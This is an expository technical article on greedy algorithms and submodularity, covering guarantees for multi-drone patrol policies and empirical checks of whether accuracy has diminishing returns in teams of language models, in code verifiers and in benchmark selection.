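Roads that recover gradually need a different guarantee. For a single agent, *Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) and earlier work by Prajapat and colleagues give algorithms that guarantee a share of 1 − c of the best possible reward. Here c is the total curvature, the largest share of its own value that an element can lose when others are already chosen. For a team, this guarantee is usually worthless. Four drones can together monitor all the roads that meet at a fifth junction, so a fifth drone there adds nothing. Then c = 1 and the guaranteed share is zero, however fast the roads recover.

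Zolfimoselo and colleagues therefore measure only the effect of old visits. Their pre-window curvature c_m is the largest share of a visit's marginal value that visits more than m steps earlier can remove, whatever other visits are present:

c_m = 1 − min F(x | B ∪ Z) / F(x | Z).

Here x is a visit at some time t, B contains only visits before time t − m, and Z is any set of visits for which F(x | Z) is positive. The value c_m is 0 if rewards add up over time. It never exceeds c, and it never rises as the window gets longer.

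For the traffic reward, a visit adds wₑ · α(a) · α(b) on each road. Old visits can shorten only the earlier gap a, and never to less than m + 1 steps. They therefore leave at least a share α(m + 1) of the marginal value, and a single visit exactly m + 1 steps earlier can bring it down to that share. Hence

c_m = 1 − α(m + 1) = e^(−β(m + 1)).

With β = 0.5 and m = 3, this is e^(−2) ≈ 0.135.

### The guarantee for gradual recovery

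Zolfimoselo and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Windowed Policy Optimization (GWPO), also finds one drone's policy at a time. Each policy uses the drone's current position and its last m positions. When computing the value of a visit, the algorithm takes into account the complete simulated flights of the earlier drones, but only the last m positions of the drone itself.

This asymmetry is necessary because the proof for GPO requires that adding a drone never lower the computed reward. That could happen if the algorithm also ignored the other drones' old visits. Suppose m = 1, β = 0.5, and one drone monitors a road at times 0 and 2. The first visit is outside the window when the second is rewarded, so the computed reward is 2, although the true reward is 1.632. If another drone monitors the road at time 1, the true reward rises to 1.787, but the computed reward falls from 2 to 1.787.

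Let J be the team's true expected reward, J* the best possible one, and G the sum of the rewards that the algorithm computes for the drones. The argument with two teams now gives J* − J ≤ G. Because each drone's own old visits are missing, G can overstate J, but by the definition of c_m, (1 − c_m) · G ≤ J. Together these inequalities give

J ≥ (1 − c_m)/(2 − c_m) · J*,

again apart from a sampling error. For β = 0.5 and m = 3, the guarantee is 0.865/1.865 ≈ 0.464. A single drone has the better guarantee 1 − c_m. On a grid of 400 junctions, with five possible moves per step, a longer window has the following effects:

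| Window m | c_m at β = 0.5 | Guarantee for one drone | Guarantee for a team | Recent paths per drone, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.393 | 0.282 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0.387 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.865 | 0.464 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.487 | 1,250,000 |

The team guarantee approaches Chen and colleagues' guarantee of 1/2 but never exceeds it. It covers rewards for which GPO has no guarantee, and it holds relative to the best policy that uses every drone's full history.

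If roads never recover, as when drones map a building, c_m = 1 for every window shorter than the flight and the guarantee is zero, so the result does not conflict with the hardness theorem. The guarantee can also be zero if roads recover at a constant rate. In that case, an extra visit between an old visit and a later one adds nothing because it only splits the same total recovery into two parts, but it would have added something without the old visit.

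Liu, Ballotta and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, cover rewards that never recover. Their method is guaranteed to achieve at least a third of the best value, minus error terms, even if agents join and leave. The guarantee holds only if the available choices don't depend on earlier actions. Cameras that can turn in any direction at every step meet this condition, but drones that move between junctions do not, because the junctions a drone can reach next depend on where it is now.

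### Experiments on a simulated city

Chen and colleagues' March 2026 paper is theoretical, but Zolfimoselo and colleagues tested its algorithm, GPO, against GWPO. They ran 20-step flights from random starting points on one simulated map of 20 by 20 junctions, with two regions of especially important roads. They evaluated every policy on the same 10,000 sets of starting points and divided the rewards by the total importance of all roads.

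With 20 drones, GWPO earned more reward than GPO when roads recovered gradually. A longer memory helped most when recovery was slow, though it took more computing time. When roads recovered fully after each step, the two algorithms performed about equally. The guarantee is weakest where memory helped most. It is 0.248 at β = 0.1 and m = 3, compared with 0.490 at β = 0.8.

The other baseline was SUBPO, in one version that uses only current positions and another that uses the history. The table shows results at β = 0.4, with m = 3 for GWPO and the better version of SUBPO in each case:

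| Drones | GWPO | SUBPO, same computing time | SUBPO, 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.248 | 0.255 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 1.031 | 1.025 | 1.084 |
| 20 | 1.808 | 1.632 | 1.826 |
| 30 | 2.445 | 2.178 | 2.321 |

With equal computing time, GWPO collected 12% more reward than SUBPO for 30 drones. With 20 times as much computing time, SUBPO collected 6% more than GWPO for six drones but still less for 30. SUBPO may do better with small teams because its policies use the positions of all drones, whereas each GWPO policy uses only its own drone's positions. GWPO ran on one processor core and SUBPO on a graphics processor, so the times depend on the hardware as well as the algorithms. The SUBPO results are averages over five training runs, while the GWPO results come from a single run.

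These experiments do not test the theorem's guarantee. To account for sampling error, the theorem subtracts 2(N − 1)(H + 1)ε from J*, the best possible reward, where N is the number of drones and ε is the accuracy of the estimated rewards. With 20 drones and the experiments' ε ≈ 0.0038, this amount is about 3.0. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless the best possible reward is above 3.0, and no method earned more than 1.83. A separate test used about a thousand times as many simulated flights, which reduced the subtracted amount to about 0.1, but GWPO's average reward hardly changed (1.802 instead of 1.805).

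### Known dynamics and exact rewards

GPO and GWPO require known dynamics, meaning the exact probability of every movement, including the effects of wind. In the experiments, all moves were deterministic, so only the starting points were random. Both algorithms also assume that drones never block or delay one another.

The algorithms must also be able to compute the exact reward of any set of visits, including visits that no drone has made. For traffic, this means knowing every road's importance and recovery rate in advance, which a real operator would have to estimate from data. An accident can also make a road important again immediately. In the model, a road's importance depends only on the time since the last visit.

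Chen and colleagues' second algorithm handles unknown dynamics but still needs exact rewards. It estimates the movement probabilities from past flights and adds a bonus for actions the drones have rarely tried. Over T flights, the total shortfall from half of the best value grows at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per flight tends to zero. The main term of the bound is H²NS√(AT), where S is the number of positions and A the number of actions. For 20 drones on the 400-junction grid, this term falls below the trivial bound only after about 500 billion flights, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

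## Do returns diminish in teams of language models?

The traffic reward for drones has a formula, so we can prove that its returns diminish. Nobody has such a formula for a team of language models. Researchers measure a team's value by running it on test questions, so whether its returns diminish is an empirical question. The greedy guarantee of 1 − 1/e for choosing a team depends on the answer.

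### What a test has to check

The pairwise test for submodularity takes 24 comparisons for four models and about 2 · 10¹⁴ for 40. Each value is also noisy because it comes from a limited number of questions.

If gains shrink as models are added in one particular order, that is much weaker evidence of submodularity. Suppose models a, b and c raise a team's accuracy by 3, 2 and 1 points when they join in that order. If c adds nothing on its own, it adds more to {a, b} than to the empty set, so accuracy is not a submodular function of the team.

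Even very simple teams can fail the test. Suppose each model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The team takes the majority answer and flips a coin if there is a tie:

| Models | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 94.2% |

The second model adds nothing, because it can only create ties. The third adds 9.6 points.

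The mutual information between a set of answers and the truth measures how much the answers reduce uncertainty about the truth. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026), a paper on choosing medical tests, states that this quantity is monotone and submodular if the observations are independent once the truth is known. The voting models meet this condition, so the information in the answers has diminishing returns even though the accuracy of the vote does not.

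### Falling averages in code verification

*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) reports gains of 14.9, 13.5 and 11.2 percentage points from adding a second, third and fourth member to a team of bug-finding programs. The four programs check code written by language models for correctness, security, performance and style. Rajan tested all 15 possible teams on 29 code samples and took the falling gains as confirmation of diminishing returns.

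However, these gains are differences between average accuracies for each team size. The correctness program alone reaches 75.9%, while each of the others reaches about 17% to 21%. It belongs to a quarter of the one-program teams, half of the pairs and three quarters of the triples, so the average rises with team size even if the other programs contribute nothing. Separating the teams removes this effect:

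| Programs | All teams | Teams with the correctness program | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 75.9% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 61.2% | 73.6% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 72.4% | |

Among teams with the correctness program, larger ones are less accurate on average. Without it, the gains grow from 2.3 to 3.4 points. Rajan also finds that teams with the security program are on average 5.2 points less accurate than those without it. The differences for the performance and style programs are 1.5 and 4.2 points.

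Accuracy is neither monotone nor submodular for individual teams. Adding the security program to the correctness program lowers accuracy from 75.9% to 69.0%, which violates monotonicity. Adding the performance program to the style program alone adds nothing, but adding it to security and style together raises accuracy from 20.7% to 24.1%, which violates submodularity. The second violation comes from a single code sample, and other code might give a different result.

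None of the 15 teams is more accurate than always answering "buggy". Because 24 of the 29 samples have bugs, that answer is right 82.8% of the time, while the best team reaches 79.3%. On a larger set of 99 samples, always answering "buggy" is right 71.7% of the time, and the full system reaches 68.7%.

Rajan's theorem that the information from the programs has diminishing returns assumes only that every two programs are independent once we know whether the code has a bug. It needs the stronger assumption that all the programs are jointly independent given the bug status. Suppose two programs output coin flips, 0 or 1, and a third outputs whichever bit makes the sum of all three even for correct code and odd for buggy code. Any two outputs are independent and contain no information about the bug, but adding the third reveals it.

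### Choosing models for a summariser

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, studied teams in which one language model, the summariser, reads the answers of several others, the proposers, and gives a final answer. They combined eight models from 2024 and 2025 with five prompts each to make 40 candidate proposers. They chose five of these using 400 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks, then measured the team's accuracy on the remaining questions. They also repeated each experiment without the strongest model.

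Adding a proposer can lower the team's accuracy here, because a proposer that is often wrong can mislead the summariser. Accuracy is therefore not monotone. A theoretical example from Zhang and colleagues shows that it is not submodular either, though they also infer this from the lack of monotonicity, which is a mistake because some submodular functions, such as cut functions, are not monotone. In the example, an ideal summariser's first guess is right 80% of the time, and two proposers disagree exactly when this guess is wrong. Each proposer's answer alone is a coin flip and does not help. Together, the two answers show when the summariser should change its guess, so adding the second proposer raises accuracy from 80% to 100% after the first added nothing.

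Greedy selection has no general guarantee for such a reward, and it is also expensive, because each value query means running the summariser on hundreds of questions. Choosing five of 40 proposers with the ordinary greedy algorithm would take 190 queries, or 76,000 calls to the summariser. Zhang and colleagues tested cheaper versions instead:

- *Model-first greedy* first picks the model that helps the current team most on average across its five prompts, then picks the best of those prompts. It makes 16,000 calls.
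- *Truth-prediction greedy* trains a small predictor on the proposers' answers and makes no calls to the summariser during selection. It judges each candidate in random teams of five, because a proposer that helps a small team may harm a full one.

The table shows the accuracy of these methods and three simpler rules. "Reduced" means without the strongest model:

| Proposers | AIME (mathematics) | AIME, reduced | CLadder (causal reasoning) | CLadder, reduced | MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | MMLU-Pro, reduced |
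|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.8% | 62.1% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 72.4% | 68.7% |
| Five most accurate | 37.7% | 36.4% | 77.7% | 78.0% | 74.6% | 66.6% |
| Accurate and diverse | 48.3% | 46.8% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Truth-prediction greedy | 61.1% | 52.2% | 76.2% | 76.1% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| Model-first greedy | 65.4% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 73.8% | 71.1% |

Of the ten methods, model-first greedy ranked first in four of the six settings, second in one and fourth in one. Its five proposers beat the full pool in five settings, which would be impossible with a monotone reward. That comparison is imperfect, though, because Zhang and colleagues had to shorten the answers to fit them all into the summariser's input.

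These results show that greedy selection can work well without a guarantee, but not how close it comes to the best of the 658,008 possible teams of five.

Scoring teams without running them takes less computation. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), from the Fudan Institute on Networking Systems of AI, scores a team by three averages: its members' accuracy, how rarely pairs of members fail on the same questions, and how much their probabilities for the answer options differ. A greedy search then chooses three of 11 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On seven benchmarks, with a trained rule for combining the answers, the chosen teams average 75.52%, compared with 74.72% for teams chosen by accuracy alone and about 71.9% for random teams.

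With 11 models there are only 165 possible teams of three, so a computer could score them all without a greedy search. The experiment therefore tests the scoring rule more than the algorithm. Since every team has three members, the experiment does not measure whether the third member adds less than the second.

### The reward depends on how the team combines its answers

The same models can be worth much more or less depending on how the team turns several answers into one. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, gave Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42 open-ended tasks and combined their answers in three ways. Other language models then judged the result against an answer from Claude Opus alone. A win rate of 0.5 means that the two were equally good:

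| How the team combines answers | Win rate | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges pick the best answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| The three models vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Another model merges the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

In the first row, the judges who picked the answers also scored them, which probably inflated the win rate of 0.810. The independent judges, who took no part in picking answers, ranked the three methods in the same order.

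Maryanskyy and colleagues describe the quality of the final answer by

Q = s · O + (1 − s) · M,

where O is the expected quality of the team's best answer, M is the average quality of its answers, and s measures how well the team selects. A perfect selector has s = 1 and a random one has s = 0.

With a perfect selector, the team's reward O has diminishing returns. The team gets the value of its best answer on each task, so O is an average of unit-demand rewards, much like the objective in facility location.

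An imperfect selector can break both properties. Suppose a strong model always gives answers of quality 1 and two weak models always give answers of quality 0. Adding weak models to the strong one leaves the best answer at quality 1 but lowers the average M. The first weak model lowers M by 1/2, from 1 to 1/2, and the second lowers it by only 1/6, from 1/2 to 1/3. The marginal value of adding a weak model therefore rises from −(1 − s)/2 to −(1 − s)/6, which violates diminishing returns for every s below 1.

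In an exploratory comparison by Maryanskyy and colleagues, replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku raised a team's win rate from 0.810 to 0.929, and from 0.611 to 0.726 with independent judges. Because Haiku replaced a member instead of joining the existing team, the comparison does not measure its marginal value. They also write that their data fit diminishing returns when judges pick the answer, but every team in their main experiment has three members, so that experiment does not test the effect of adding one.

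### The submodularity ratio

A function that is not submodular may still be close to it. Das and Kempe introduced a measure of this in 2011, the submodularity ratio γ. For groups of up to r elements it is

γ = min Σ f(x | S) / f(L | S),

where the sum runs over all x in L, and f(L | S) is what the elements of L add to S together. The minimum is over all disjoint sets S and L for which L has at most r elements and f(L | S) is positive. If f is monotone and submodular, γ = 1. For the lock, γ = 0, because each key alone adds nothing.

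The ratio fits directly into the greedy proof. Line 3 of that proof states that the elements of the best set add no more together than they do separately. With a ratio of γ, they add at most 1/γ times as much together. Each round then closes at least γ/k of the gap to the best value, instead of 1/k, so greedy guarantees a share of 1 − e^(−γ):

| γ | 1 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share | 0.632 | 0.523 | 0.330 | 0 |

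The value of 0.74 comes from an example by Bingham in which Y is the sum of two measurements and some noise, all independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Each measurement alone gives 0.203 units of information about Y, and both together give 0.549, so γ = (0.203 + 0.203)/0.549 ≈ 0.74. Together they give more than the sum of their separate amounts because knowing one measurement removes some of the variation that hides the effect of the other.

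This guarantee still requires a monotone function, so it does not apply to a team's accuracy when adding a weak member can lower it.

### Why a sampled ratio can be too high

Computing γ exactly requires checking every pair of disjoint sets, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *KITE*, did this for the choice of examples to include in a language model's prompt. Their reward is the reduction in a mathematical measure of uncertainty about the answer to a given query. It is monotone but not submodular. They used 500 examples from each of five data sets, sampled many combinations of S, L and a query, and recorded the lowest ratio they found:

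| Data set | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 0.748 | 0.685 | 0.689 | 0.716 |
| MRPC | 0.876 | 0.840 | 0.816 | 0.887 |
| HellaSwag | 0.395 | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.908 |

The lowest sampled value, 0.395, would give a guarantee of about 0.33 if it were γ, but it is only an upper bound on γ, and a guarantee requires a lower bound. γ is the minimum over all combinations, and a sample can easily miss the worst one. If L has five of the 500 examples, there are about 2.6 · 10¹¹ ways to choose L alone.

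The error can be large. In the HellaSwag row, sampling gave a ratio of 0.908 for r = 30, but the true ratio is at most 0.395, the value found for r = 5. The true ratio cannot rise with r, because every set of up to five elements is also a set of up to 30. Singh and colleagues also measured these ratios with a smoothing parameter of 1 or more, but used 0.02 in their experiments on accuracy. They note that more smoothing brings the ratio closer to 1, so it may be lower in the accuracy experiments.

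The paper gives a lower bound, γ ≥ 1/(1 + (r − 1)μ), where μ is the largest similarity between two examples on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof leaves out higher-order terms, and the bound can fail. When two examples have μ = 0.4 and their similarities to the query are equal in size but opposite in sign, the bound is about 0.71, but the actual ratio is 0.6. The full calculation gives the weaker bound 1 − (r − 1)μ, which is uninformative for r = 5 when μ is 0.25 or more.

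With the selected examples, GPT-5.2 nevertheless averaged 82.9% accuracy on seven classification data sets, compared with 81.7% for the best alternative method.

### Choosing benchmarks with a submodular objective

Another approach is to choose an objective that is submodular by construction. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) does this to reduce the number of benchmarks needed to evaluate a language model. Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, so one can run a new model on a few and predict its other scores. The problem is to choose which k of the N benchmarks to run.

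Smola recommends selecting benchmarks with a facility location objective, which adds up each benchmark's highest correlation with any selected benchmark, counting negative correlations as zero. Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum total.

A more direct objective is explained variance, which adds up the share of each benchmark's variance that the selected benchmarks predict together, but it is not submodular. Suppose one benchmark measures reasoning and familiarity with the answer format in equal parts, a second measures only familiarity with the format, and three near-copies measure only reasoning. The format benchmark alone explains 1.5 units of variance, all of its own and half of the mixed benchmark's. If the mixed benchmark is already selected, adding the format benchmark explains 2 more units, because reasoning ability can be worked out from the two scores together.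 Under facility location, adding it contributes only about 0.3, because it is a better proxy than the mixed benchmark only for itself.

Facility location ignores such combinations, but this made little difference in Smola's experiments. On 11 tables of real scores, explained variance was significantly better than facility location in only a few comparisons, and by at most 0.005 in R², the share of variance in the unselected scores that the predictions explain.

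The guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, applies to the objective, not to the accuracy of the predictions (R²). The two differ because the objective also counts the variance of the selected benchmarks, which don't need to be predicted. Suppose we run five of ten benchmarks, and the best choice explains 9 of the 10 units of variance. Five of those units belong to the selected benchmarks, so R² is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. A choice that explains 63% as much, or about 5.7 units, has an R² of only 0.14. Smola finds that greedy comes much closer to the optimum than this on real data.

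The guarantee also takes the estimated correlations as given. One of Smola's tables covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks but has only about a third of the scores, and too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. The greedy choice still reaches 63% of the best value computed from those estimates, even if they predict the next model's scores poorly.
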